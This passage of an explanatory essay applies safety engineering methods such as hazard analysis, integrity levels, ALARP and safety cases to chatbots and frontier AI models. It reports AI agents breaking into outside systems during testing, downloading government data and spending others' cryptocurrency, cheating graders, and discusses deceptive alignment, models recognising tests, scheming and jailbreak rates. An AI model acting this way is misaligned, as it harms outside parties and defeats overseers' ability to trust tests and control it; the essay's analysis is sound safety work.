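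The company's own feedback is biased in a way car makers would recognise, because people complain when a chatbot refuses a harmless request, but someone who has died cannot report that it failed to help. Trained reviewers should therefore check a random sample of long conversations that the classifiers did not flag, with strict protection for users' privacy. Reviewing only flagged chats would miss the failures that the classifiers did not detect, which are the ones the company most needs to find.

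### Arguments over responsibility

Safety engineers would expect an analysis like this before release. Outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI analysed internally before it released GPT-4o, but some of its public record resembles the "fly-fix-fly" approach of early aviation. OpenAI already tested its models for suicide and self-harm, but it did not announce until October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch, that it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. Hindsight makes such gaps look more obvious than they were. Even so, nobody needs special knowledge of language models to ask what happens if the chatbot stops directing a user to help too soon.

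The companies' defenders reply that causation is hard to show. Many people who discuss suicide with a chatbot were already ill, and some would have died without it. This matters greatly in a lawsuit over one death but less in hazard analysis, which aims to prevent harm before anyone can prove that it has occurred. It is also hard to show that the safeguards save lives, because researchers have no baseline like the human crash rates they use to judge robotaxis. A fair comparison would need similar people who used a different chatbot, or none.

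Refusing to talk can also do harm. The FDA's committee expected a prescribed therapy chatbot to shorten waiting times and supplement crisis services, and some people will confide in software but not in anyone they know. Suppose that, among 1.2 million people at risk in a week, a chatbot leads 120 away from a suicide attempt and 60 towards one. Shutting it down would do more harm than good. But the 60 would still have a complaint if an affordable safeguard could have protected them, as Koopman argues about pedestrians hit by robotaxis.

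Users also differ, so the same reply can comfort one person and alienate another, a point the clinicians' disagreements support. Differences between users are a good reason not to prescribe exact wording, but that reason hardly applies to instructions for self-harm, which no clinician would want a chatbot to give a suicidal teenager.

The last defence is that a chatbot produces speech, which engineers have no business certifying as they would a valve. In May 2025, the judge in Garcia's case declined to hold, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was protected speech. She allowed product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. Most of the requirements above also concern design, including how long the service stays cautious, whether information carries over between chats and how the company tests before release. A rule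 about which opinions a chatbot may express would be much harder to defend, and preventing the hazards above does not require one.

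## How safety engineers read claims of frontier risk

A hazard analysis of a chatbot can start with a known product and its users, but many warnings about frontier models specify neither. Some researchers fear that a model could help somebody build a biological weapon, attack a power grid or escape its developer's control, whatever products companies make from it. Some safety engineers consider such claims too vague to assess, while others think engineers can assess them with adapted methods.

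### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues use "downstream" safety for the assessment of a product in its context of use, and "upstream" safety for the assessment of a general-purpose model itself. They use a humanoid robot to show why context matters. In a care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers limit its force. In a factory it mainly endangers maintenance staff, who must be able to disable it before they start work.

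| | Downstream safety | Upstream safety |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A product in a stated use | A general-purpose model |
| Harms | Mainly physical | Also cyberattacks and political manipulation |
| Search for risk | Engineers identify hazards and trace their causes | Developers measure what the model can do and consider the effect on society |
| Main protections | Backups, varied designs and dependable components | Testing, retraining and filters |
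| Timing | Most scrutiny comes before deployment | Testing continues as the model changes |

Downstream safety rests on the study of how faults cause failures. McDermid and colleagues know of no equivalent science for upstream safety. They suggest that in practice developers rely on measuring capabilities and improving the model whenever a test reveals a problem. This is better than the old "fly-fix-fly" approach because developers can find problems before anyone gets hurt. However, they find only the problems their tests trigger.

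The two kinds of work overlap. A developer who tests a model before anyone has built a product with it is in much the same position as a radar supplier who designs for an unknown vehicle, although the supplier can at least assume that the radar will go into a car.

### Why a dangerous capability is not a hazard

Google DeepMind's safety framework sets thresholds for four dangerous capabilities in a model: acquiring resources to run more copies of itself, helping people develop biological threats, automating cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. McDermid and colleagues compare these capabilities to what aircraft engineers call "particular risks", failures whose effects can spread far beyond the part that failed. They do not count the capabilities as hazards, because the harm depends on the application.

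The standard example is a jet engine that bursts and throws fragments through its casing. The aircraft loses thrust, and the fragments may also cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines. An analyst who studied each line separately might conclude that every one had a good backup, but miss that one burst could cut both a line and its backup. Engineers therefore have to study the burst itself.

The comparison fits frontier models well in one respect. A model that can automate cyberattacks threatens hospitals, banks and power companies at once, and someone assessing a hospital's software would see only a small part of that threat. McDermid and colleagues add that a model able to speed up AI research could be a common cause of the other three dangers. They also suggest treating the theft of a model's weights, its learned parameters, as a particular risk.

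The comparison with aircraft makes current knowledge of AI risk look better than it is. Aircraft designers can work out where fragments may fly and route the lines accordingly, but nobody has a comparable picture of how the effects of a stolen model would spread through society. McDermid and colleagues say that methods for exploring this systematically still have to be developed.

### From a model's failings to a product's hazards

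Upstream researchers have also studied how models go wrong. One example is distributional shift, where the conditions of use differ from those in the training data. Another is reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. McDermid and colleagues propose turning such failings into "deviation classes", which product analysts could use as prompts, much as a HAZOP team uses guidewords.

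They sketch this for a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany. "Distributional shift" is too general to act on, so the analysts ask narrower questions. Does Germany have signs that France lacks? Do signs that look the same mean the same thing? Are they the same size, so that the car can detect them from the same distance?

Suppose, with invented figures, that the car recognises a French speed sign at 90 metres and that the German sign is only two-thirds as wide. The German sign looks equally large to the camera only at 60 metres. A car travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres a second, has to slow to 50 km/h by the time it reaches the sign. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres a second every second, it needs

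27.8 × 0.5 + (27.8² − 13.9²) ÷ (2 × 5) ≈ 72 metres.

The car manages this in France but passes the German sign at more than 60 km/h. The analysts now require either that the network recognise the smaller sign from at least 72 metres or that the car approach more slowly.

The method works for reading road signs because the task is narrow and everyone can agree on what counts as a deviation. McDermid and colleagues concede that deviations are much less clearly defined for general-purpose AI, and they call their proposal speculative. They also expect analysts would need software, because working through every application by hand would take far too long.

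### The argument from context

Many safety engineers object to judging a model apart from its use at all. Their argument has three steps:

1. Safety means the absence of intolerable harm in a particular use, so a claim of safety has to state the use.
2. A general-purpose model has no particular use.
3. Nobody can therefore justify calling such a model safe.

Khlaaf's argument starts from standard doctrine. Ryan and McDermid (2024) write in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that every safety case should describe the domain and conditions in which the system will operate. General-purpose models have so many applications that she thinks their risks are impossible to evaluate until someone narrows the range. She proposes that developers define an operational design domain for each AI system, as car makers do for automated driving, and assess the hazards within it.

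Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no test for a "generic" vehicle. They accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that the companies keep the engineers' words but replace the methods behind them. They worry mainly about military use, where officials might take a model's high scores on general tests as evidence that it can help choose targets. Their argument is strongest here, because the use is known and a general score is a poor substitute for testing the system in that use.

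Dobbe directs his version at the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts wrote for governments in 2025. Its glossary defines a "system" as AI models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters. Dobbe objects that this leaves out the people who use the system and the rules they work under. A hospital that let only trained staff use a diagnostic model would make patients safer, but that rule would not be part of the system as the glossary defines it.

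Dobbe also objects to the glossary's definition of safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". The same output can be harmless in one place and deadly in another, so nobody can judge safety from outputs alone. He admits that the definition also mentions malicious use and costly malfunctions "in high-stakes settings", which leaves some room for context. The experts also recommend system safety methods, but he complains that they leave this advice out of their executive summary.

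Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He draws on what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Physical materials limit what a machine's designer can attempt, but software does not, so people keep adding functions until nobody understands what the program should or should not do. He considers general-purpose models the extreme case of this problem. For safety-critical work, he would often prefer a simpler model or no AI.

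The argument from context is sound when applied to claims that a model is safe, because such a claim requires ruling out intolerable harm in every likely use. But one realistic use that leads to serious harm is enough to call a model dangerous. The argument therefore counts much more against a company that advertises a safe model than against a researcher who warns about a dangerous one.

### Dangers that need no particular product

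Frontier researchers can reply that some dangers are present in almost every context. If a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, it hardly matters whether a company sells it as a tutor or a travel assistant. Governments similarly restrict some chemicals without first analysing what each buyer plans to do with them. But this argument applies to only a few capabilities. The danger of a model acquiring computing power, for example, still depends on how the model uses it.

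The developer's own site is also a context. Before release, a model already runs there on known computers, with known tools and staff, in tests that somebody designed. An engineer could analyse that system like any other. One obvious hazard is that the model could reach a computer outside the test.

That hazard led to losses in 2026. In *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*, Chan (2026) recalls two disclosures from July: an OpenAI system had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had hacked into three organisations during testing. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

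Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, which the company's first search had missed. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, whose impact the company called minimal. In these, models had worked around restrictions or submitted a form they should not have, sometimes on US government websites.

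*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 such cases by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and the company found or disclosed them only months later. In one, an agent downloaded government data without permission, and in another an agent spent someone else's cryptocurrency.

These incidents weaken one part of the sceptics' case. In 2025, Khlaaf and West wrote of the "speculative ascription of autonomy" to such models. A year later, models that no customer had yet used took unauthorised actions on outside systems, so a developer that waited for a product before analysing the hazards would have been too late. But the incidents are weak evidence of catastrophic risk. Anthropic reports that its models kept to their assigned exercises and never tried to conceal what they did. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use,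 where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

They also support the engineers' way of working. A hazard analysis should find a fault such as a wrongly connected test network, and late discovery is a failure of feedback. Training may also have contributed. In the government data case, Forlini reports, OpenAI's automated grader marked some of the agent's answers correct. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggests that earlier training had rewarded cheating whenever the scoring program failed to detect it. An engineer would call this a systematic failure, since the same flaw in the scoring would produce the same behaviour again. OpenAI has since improved its grading and blocked access to the live internet during training and evaluation. Blocking access ranks higher than better grading in Guide 51's order of remedies, because it protects outsiders even if the model behaves badly.

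### Capability thresholds and integrity levels

Feakins and colleagues see a possible parallel between safety integrity levels (SILs) and the capability levels that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. Both are graded and lead to stronger protection where the danger is greater. But a capability level describes what a model can do, whereas a SIL sets how dependable a protection must be.

For the pressure vessel, a capability threshold would be like a rule that every vessel above a certain pressure needs an automatic shutdown. SIL 3 adds a requirement that the shutdown fail no more than once in each 1,000 times it is needed. With only the threshold, the owner knows when to install a shutdown but not how reliable it must be. Khlaaf and West make a similar complaint about frontier frameworks, in which companies promise that their models will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining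 the term or stating how improbable the catastrophe must be.

A developer could combine the two. Suppose a model crosses the threshold for biological weapons, that 100 people a year seriously try to get its help, and that one in 100 of those who succeeded would carry out an attack. Suppose also that society would tolerate one such attack in 10,000 years. The safeguards may then fail in at most

10⁻⁴ ÷ (100 × 0.01) = 10⁻⁴

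of attempts, which is the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. If they failed in one attempt out of ten, the expected rate would be one attack every ten years.

All these inputs are invented, and real estimates would be very uncertain, which is a good reason not to trust the exact result. But even a rough target would show if a safeguard were a thousand times too weak.

The tolerable rate raises a separate problem because it is a judgement about other people's lives. Khlaaf and West cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technologists should measure the risk and leave the public and its representatives to decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now do both.

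### Tens of percent and one in a million

McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to "jailbreak" a model, or get around its safety training with a clever prompt, can succeed tens of percent of the time. Engineers may aim for one dangerous failure in a million hours or operations. Frontier models therefore seem very far from an acceptable standard, but McDermid and colleagues add that this depends on the context of use.

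The two rates have different denominators. If 20 percent of jailbreak attempts succeed, and one conversation in a million is such an attempt, one conversation in five million ends in a jailbreak. That rate would meet the engineers' target, but it is misleading in the opposite direction, like judging a fire alarm by all the hours in which there was no fire. The right measure for a safeguard that acts on demand is its failures per demand, and 20 percent is too high even for SIL 1, which allows at most 10 percent.

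The comparison with SIL 1 is fair only if a successful jailbreak is the harm the safeguard is supposed to prevent. Some jailbreaks produce nothing worse than an insult, and even a dangerous answer may omit a step the attacker cannot work out. Other protections matter too. Google DeepMind's framework refers to keeping "incidents" below a set level. McDermid and colleagues suggest interpreting an incident as an occasion when one protection has to act and several others remain, which is more reasonable than the alarming interpretation that an incident could be a biological attack.

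Attackers can also make the true position worse than the test result. Somebody who fails can try again, and with a 20 percent chance each time, five independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent.

If an attacker publishes a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, people with no skill can use it until the developer fixes the weakness. By contrast, a valve that sticks in one factory doesn't make valves elsewhere stick. A single success rate per attempt therefore understates the risk from a determined attacker, and a developer should also measure how long a skilled team takes to break through and how quickly the developer can respond.

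### When the severity is human extinction

Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so a one in ten chance of extinction and a one in a trillion chance would get the same risk rating. The assessment could not help anyone choose between a dangerous model and a far less dangerous one, or between safeguards.

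Feakins and colleagues use the ALARP principle, which requires risk to be reduced "as low as reasonably practicable". The developer asks how much each further measure would reduce the risk and whether its cost would be grossly disproportionate to that reduction, without having to put a value on the whole risk. If the cost would be grossly disproportionate, Feakins and colleagues accept that the risk owner might deploy the system anyway.

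This can be calculated if extinction is counted as the deaths of the eight billion people now alive, leaving out future generations. The table uses the British figures of about £1 million per death prevented and a disproportion factor of ten.

| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected deaths prevented | Cost that ALARP could require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | £80 trillion |
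| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | £80 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | £80 million |

Unlike the infinite rating, these finite figures can be used to compare measures. They also depend heavily on the probability. The top figure is roughly a year's output of the world economy, while a large AI company could easily pay the bottom one. ALARP makes the calculation possible but does not resolve the main dispute, which is over the probability itself. Well-informed people disagree about the risk from frontier models by more than the range of this table, and there is no crash record or failure rate to settle the matter.

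It would still prevent a developer from refusing a cheap measure, such as cutting a test network off from the internet, merely because the danger seemed improbable. The developer might also have to delay a release or limit access to the model, after taking into account the benefits people would lose in the meantime.

ALARP applies only to risks low enough to tolerate, and that limit is hard to set for extinction. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed. A one in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction would expose each person to that same risk. 800,000 separate deaths a year worldwide would too, but humanity would still exist after a century of those deaths, whereas a century of the extinction risk would have about a 1 percent chance of ending it. Measures of individual risk can't distinguish such cases, so engineers use measures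 of "societal risk", which account for how many people die together. On any such measure, the limit for extinction should be far below one in 10,000 a year.

A company that decides for itself which safety measures are disproportionate is weighing its own costs against risks to everyone else. In Britain, a chemical company's judgement has to satisfy inspectors. Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI still lacks the established regulations and standards that engineers in other industries use to derive safety requirements.

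### Tests that a model can recognise

The usual statistics treat test results as a sample of what will happen in service. This assumes that a component, such as a valve, cannot tell when it is being tested. Feakins and colleagues include "deceptive alignment" among their hazardous events, meaning that a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Such a model would have a reason to behave well whenever it recognised a test.

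Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its model is deceptive. If a deceptive model would recognise every test, it would pass them all, just as a trustworthy one would. After a million clean tests, the developer should still put the chance at 5 percent.

If the model mistakes one test in 100 for real use, and misbehaves whenever it does so, testing becomes useful again. It would get through 300 tests without a failure with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent. By Bayes' rule, a clean result would then reduce the chance that the model is deceptive to

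(0.05 × 0.049) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.049) ≈ 0.3 percent.

If a model suspects it is being tested in 297 of 300 tests, only the other three provide evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. At that rate, a developer would need to run 300,000 tests to get 3,000 in which the model doesn't suspect a test.

The same doubt applies to evidence that training has made a model more honest. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 percent of cases to under 1 percent. They treat the remaining cases as a candidate for residual risk. This is reasonable if the training removed the tendency to scheme, but if it partly taught the model to recognise the tests, the remaining risk in real use could be well above 1 percent.

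Anthropic's incidents involved the opposite confusion, since its models had been told that real systems were simulated. But when Anthropic edited one transcript to include stronger signs that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 attacked anyway, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that attacks a simulated target would stop if it knew the target was real.

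Engineers can respond by relying less on tests. Feakins and colleagues observe that aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, not because they pass tests. Tests such as firing birds into an engine are one part of the argument that an aircraft is safe. For a frontier model, the other parts could include how the developer chose the training data, what behaviour the training rewarded, and which outside systems the model can reach. Physical isolation is especially valuable because it works whether or not the model recognises that it is being tested.

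### Engineers who take frontier risk seriously

Safety engineers can take frontier risk seriously. McDermid contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Dobbe criticises. Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier AI is already safety-critical in some uses, because its failure could kill people. Even Khlaaf and West accept that applying systematic safety thinking to capability tests can be constructive, though they deny that the tests are a hazard analysis.

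Feakins and colleagues mainly object that frontier researchers start too late and look too narrowly. Some of those researchers define a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether training a model to have the wrong goal becomes a hazardous event only when the expected damage passes that threshold. An engineer would record the problem as soon as someone noticed it, rate its severity, and keep it in the log until the developer had dealt with it. A flaw that causes minor harm in today's model could cause much greater harm in a more capable one.

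McDermid and colleagues would also divide the work between regulators. A shipping authority should assess AI that plans voyages, because it understands ships, but it has neither the powers nor the staff to consider what the underlying model could do elsewhere. A national AI regulator would handle the direct use of general-purpose models and risks that cross industries, such as the booking systems for every form of transport failing in the same way at once. It would also need authority over testing and internal use, because the agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 did so before any regulator had a product to approve.

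## Safety cases, from nuclear plants to frontier models

British regulators ask the operator of a nuclear plant for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. AI companies have borrowed the idea, and OpenAI now wants such an argument before it continues training its most capable models.

Feakins and colleagues take the definition from a 2007 British defence standard, which also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". A folder of test results does not qualify, because it lacks an explanation of why the results show the system is safe.

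### Making the operator argue

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. They suit regulation that sets goals. The regulator tells an operator to keep the risk tolerable, rather than which valve to install, and the operator has to explain how it does so. This leaves room for designs that no rulebook covers, and the people who know the plant best do most of the safety analysis. The drawback is that judging an argument takes time and expertise, whereas an inspector can check a valve against a rule in minutes. The operator also knows more about the argument's weak points than the inspector does.

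Other industries took up the method, sometimes after a disaster. In 1988 explosions and fire on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people, and 1992 regulations required safety cases for British offshore platforms. Engineers now write them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. They start the case early in a project and keep revising it until the system is retired.

### Goal Structuring Notation

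A gap in an argument is easy to miss in a 300-page document. Tim Kelly of the University of York addressed this in a 1999 thesis on Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which engineers use to draw the argument as a tree, with a different shape for each kind of statement. The examples here use the pressure vessel from earlier sections.

| Element | Shape | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim the author must support | The vessel ruptures no more than once in 20,000 years |
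| Context | Rounded rectangle | The conditions in which the claim applies | This plant, with its present pump |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The way the author divides a goal into smaller ones | Consider how often the pressure gets too high, and how often the shutdown then fails |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Something the author relies on without proof | Technicians test the valves every year |
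| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for a choice | The regulator accepts this rupture rate |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Valve test records |

A small argument for the vessel looks like this:

- **Goal 1:** The vessel ruptures no more than once in 20,000 years.
  - **Strategy:** Multiply the rate of high pressure by the probability that the shutdown fails.
    - **Goal 2:** The pressure reaches 12 bar no more than once in ten years. **Solution:** records of 30 years of operation without such an event.
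    - **Goal 3:** The shutdown fails in no more than one of 2,000 demands. **Solution:** the reliability calculation and the valve test records.
    - **Goal 4:** Nothing that drives up the pressure also disables the shutdown. **Solution:** the common cause analysis.

The strategy multiplies 1/10 by 1/2,000, which gives one rupture in 20,000 years. If a reviewer discovers that the controller and the shutdown read the same pressure gauge, then Goal 4 is false, so the multiplication is invalid and Goal 1 is no longer supported. In a long report, the reviewer might never have connected the gauge with the rupture rate.

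A tidy tree can make an argument look stronger than it is. If the reviewer is 95 percent sure of each of Goals 2, 3 and 4, and her doubts about them are unrelated, she can be only 0.95³ ≈ 86 percent sure that the whole argument holds. Authors can attach a separate argument about how much confidence a step deserves. They mark unfinished goals with a diamond. GSN is well established in defence. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in it.

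### AMLAS and the BIG argument

Researchers at York adapted the method to machine learning in 2021 with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). For each of six stages of development, AMLAS provides an argument in GSN with blanks for the developers to fill in. The table applies it to the pedestrian detector from the section on harm without malfunction.

| Stage | What the developers must argue | Pedestrian detector |
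|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The network's task follows from the hazard analysis of the car | The camera and network may miss one pedestrian in 10,000 |
| Requirements | Measurable requirements capture that task | The network detects the person in at least 7 of 14 frames |
| Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | The images include enough people pushing bicycles at night |
| Learning | The choice of network and training method was sound | The team explains why it preferred this network to a smaller one |
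| Verification | The trained network meets its requirements on data its developers have not seen | The network misses nobody in 30,000 independent encounters |
| Deployment | The network still meets them in the real car | Engineers repeat tests with the car's own camera and computer |

A team that follows AMLAS has to justify its choice of data as well as report a test score. An assessor can then ask why the team thinks 3,000 night scenes are enough. AMLAS does not provide that justification, so a careless team could fill in every blank and still have a weak argument.

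AMLAS also needs a defined task, which a general-purpose model lacks. In 2025 Habli, Hawkins, McDermid and other York researchers proposed the BIG argument to cover both kinds of AI. The letters stand for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The argument weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns, joins the social and technical sides of the case, and builds on established safety practice. McDermid and colleagues sketch a structure of this kind with four modules. Suppose a shipping company adapts a large language model to plan voyages for a ship with no crew:

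| Module | Question for the ship |
|---|---|
| AI ethics | Do the people affected, such as fishing crews, accept the balance of risks and benefits? |
| System safety | If the plan is bad, will the ship's radar and collision avoidance prevent an accident? |
| Purpose-specific model | Does the adapted model plan safe routes, and does it consult current charts? |
| General-purpose model | What dangerous abilities does the original model have, and do its guardrails work? |

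The shipping company would probably write the first three and the model's developer the fourth. This makes sense because the company cannot inspect the training data and the developer cannot foresee the voyages. However, each could rely on work the other has not done. The developer may assume that customers check the model's answers, while the company assumes that the developer has tested the model's knowledge of geography. Somebody has to compare these assumptions, as a car maker must when it buys a radar that the supplier designed using assumptions about the vehicle.

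### The loss of a Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which its manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished in 2005.

In an independent review published in 2009, the senior barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably escaped onto a very hot air duct, a danger that had been part of the design for decades. The safety case analysts had listed a fire in that part of the aircraft as a hazard, but the ministry's team wrongly classed the risk as tolerable. BAE Systems had left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified when it presented its work as complete. QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, did not check that work properly. Haddon-Cave found that people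 treated the safety case as paperwork because they widely believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying.

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that only confirms what its authors already believed. Leveson argued in a 2011 paper that the safety case method itself encourages this. Someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it is not, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson would rather have engineers spend their effort on hazard analysis, which has the opposite aim of finding out how the system could hurt someone.

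The Nimrod safety case fits her description well. Defenders of safety cases answer that this one was badly done, and that a proper safety case reports the results of a hazard analysis rather than replacing it. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but reform them. He recommended shorter ones, written by the people who run the system, and proposed calling them "risk cases" to remind people of their purpose. Others want someone outside the team to write the strongest argument against the case.

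These remedies are reasonable, but they depend on how well people carry them out. The Nimrod team had both a list of hazards and an independent adviser. An outside critic would have helped only if they had enough time and access to find the hot duct, and enough authority to make the ministry act.

### Four arguments about a frontier model

Two papers brought safety cases to frontier AI in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) presents them as a complement to AI companies' existing safety frameworks. A framework is a policy for the whole company, while a safety case concerns one system. Developers could use a safety case when deciding whether to release a model, and regulators could use it to check compliance.

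*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes four kinds of argument, which developers would combine differently as models become more capable:

| Argument | Claim | Nearest engineering counterpart | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | A syringe too small to hold a harmful dose | Testers may fail to bring out an ability the model has |
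| Control | Existing safeguards would prevent a catastrophe | Guards and monitors | The safeguards may share a weakness |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended | Safety of the intended functionality | The model may behave well only in tests |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the model safe | An independent assessor | The adviser may share the model's flaws |

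Clymer and colleagues also rated sixteen narrower arguments by how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would work for very powerful models. None got the top rating on all three. Those rated best overall included monitoring and having the model write out its reasoning where people can read it.

The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases the same year. Its researchers have since written sample cases, including an argument that a model cannot help much with cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their frameworks.

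McDermid and colleagues have the strongest doubts about deference, because in effect one AI guards another. Two models with the same training data will probably have similar limitations, which is a common cause failure. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that an AI adviser would notice it nine times in ten and never raise a false alarm. If the adviser approves the model, the chance of a hidden goal falls to

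(0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1) ≈ 0.5 percent.

Now suppose that half of hidden goals come from training data the adviser shares, and that it always misses those. It then misses 55 percent of hidden goals overall, and its approval reduces the chance of a hidden goal only to about 2.8 percent.

McDermid and colleagues suggest an adviser with a different design and different data. This would help, although many companies train on much the same internet text. They also compare deference to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program will eventually stop. It has been proved that no program can do this for every possible program. This comparison is weaker because the proof rules out a perfect judge of all programs, while a developer needs only a good judge of one model, and human assessors aren't perfect either.

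### The objections from York

Feakins and colleagues welcome the frontier work but think it uses the name "safety case" without much of the method. Their longest objection is to cases that cover only deployment. Clymer and colleagues focused on the decision to release a model and on a limited "deployment window" afterwards. A developer that starts the argument at that stage can show only that its tests found nothing wrong. By then it is too late to leave dangerous material out of the training data, or to reject a design whose reasoning nobody can read.

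The objection fits the papers of 2024 better than practice in late 2026. Clymer and colleagues said their framework could be adapted to decisions about training, and OpenAI has since begun to do that. Feakins and colleagues also criticise the UK institute researchers' idea of writing a separate case for "pretraining", the first and largest stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. This criticism is less convincing, because engineers routinely divide large cases into modules, as in the BIG argument, and the division does no harm if somebody checks that the modules fit together.

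The next complaint is that the sample case on cyberattacks supports its claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Suppose a model fails all of 50 hacking tasks. A sceptical reader will ask whether the tasks resemble real attacks, whether the testers tried as hard as a criminal would, and whether the model was failing on purpose. Even if the tasks are a fair sample, the 3/n rule shows only that the model would succeed at fewer than about 6 percent of such tasks, which is not enough to support a claim of no risk.

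Feakins and colleagues are right to fault this claim, because it is far too broad for a test result to support alone. But not every claim needs a separate box for its argument. In GSN, too, the lowest goals rest directly on evidence, including those in Feakins and colleagues' own example. Authors can repair the broad claim by narrowing it and arguing for each missing step. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers some help by classifying types of argument, such as comparing a new system with an existing one or showing that it follows recognised standards.

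Clymer and colleagues also recommended that a regulator review a "risk case", the argument that a model is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. The AI researchers missed this history, but it is weak evidence against having both documents, because the ministry rejected a replacement for safety cases rather than a second opinion. McDermid and colleagues, who include Habli, see "considerable merit" in having a team of critics argue against the developer, which is also the most direct remedy for confirmation bias.

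Finally, Feakins and colleagues accuse frontier researchers of neglecting the organisation behind the model. They criticise researchers at the UK institute for implying that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. A more capable model probably needs a more careful company, because the company's mistakes can do more damage. The Nimrod's hot duct was a technical fault, but it went unfixed because of how three organisations worked. The institute's researchers have a point if they mean that good culture is not enough. Careful people can still train a dangerous model without knowing it, so a safety case also needs technical evidence.

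### Whether companies can produce such cases

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted that AI companies would soon be able to show a high level of safety for very capable models. He expected that requiring safety cases anyway would lead to bad arguments and pressure to believe them. He would rather have companies publish risk reports that state how large the danger is and what evidence they have, even when the danger is high.

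Feakins and colleagues answer that a safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk, and that Greenblatt has rediscovered the engineers' complaint about paper safety. This is a good answer about what a case should contain, but it doesn't address his prediction, because a company may collect the evidence honestly and find that it doesn't support release. In other industries the operator then has to change the design or keep the plant shut, but an AI company with competitors might lower the standard instead.

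There is some evidence for that worry. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the campaigner Nathan Calvin's charge that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it cannot provide enough assurance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to talk of auditing safety cases, because companies do not yet make standardised claims that outsiders could verify. Both points suggest asking companies for honest arguments now, without treating the existence of a document as proof of safety.

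### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

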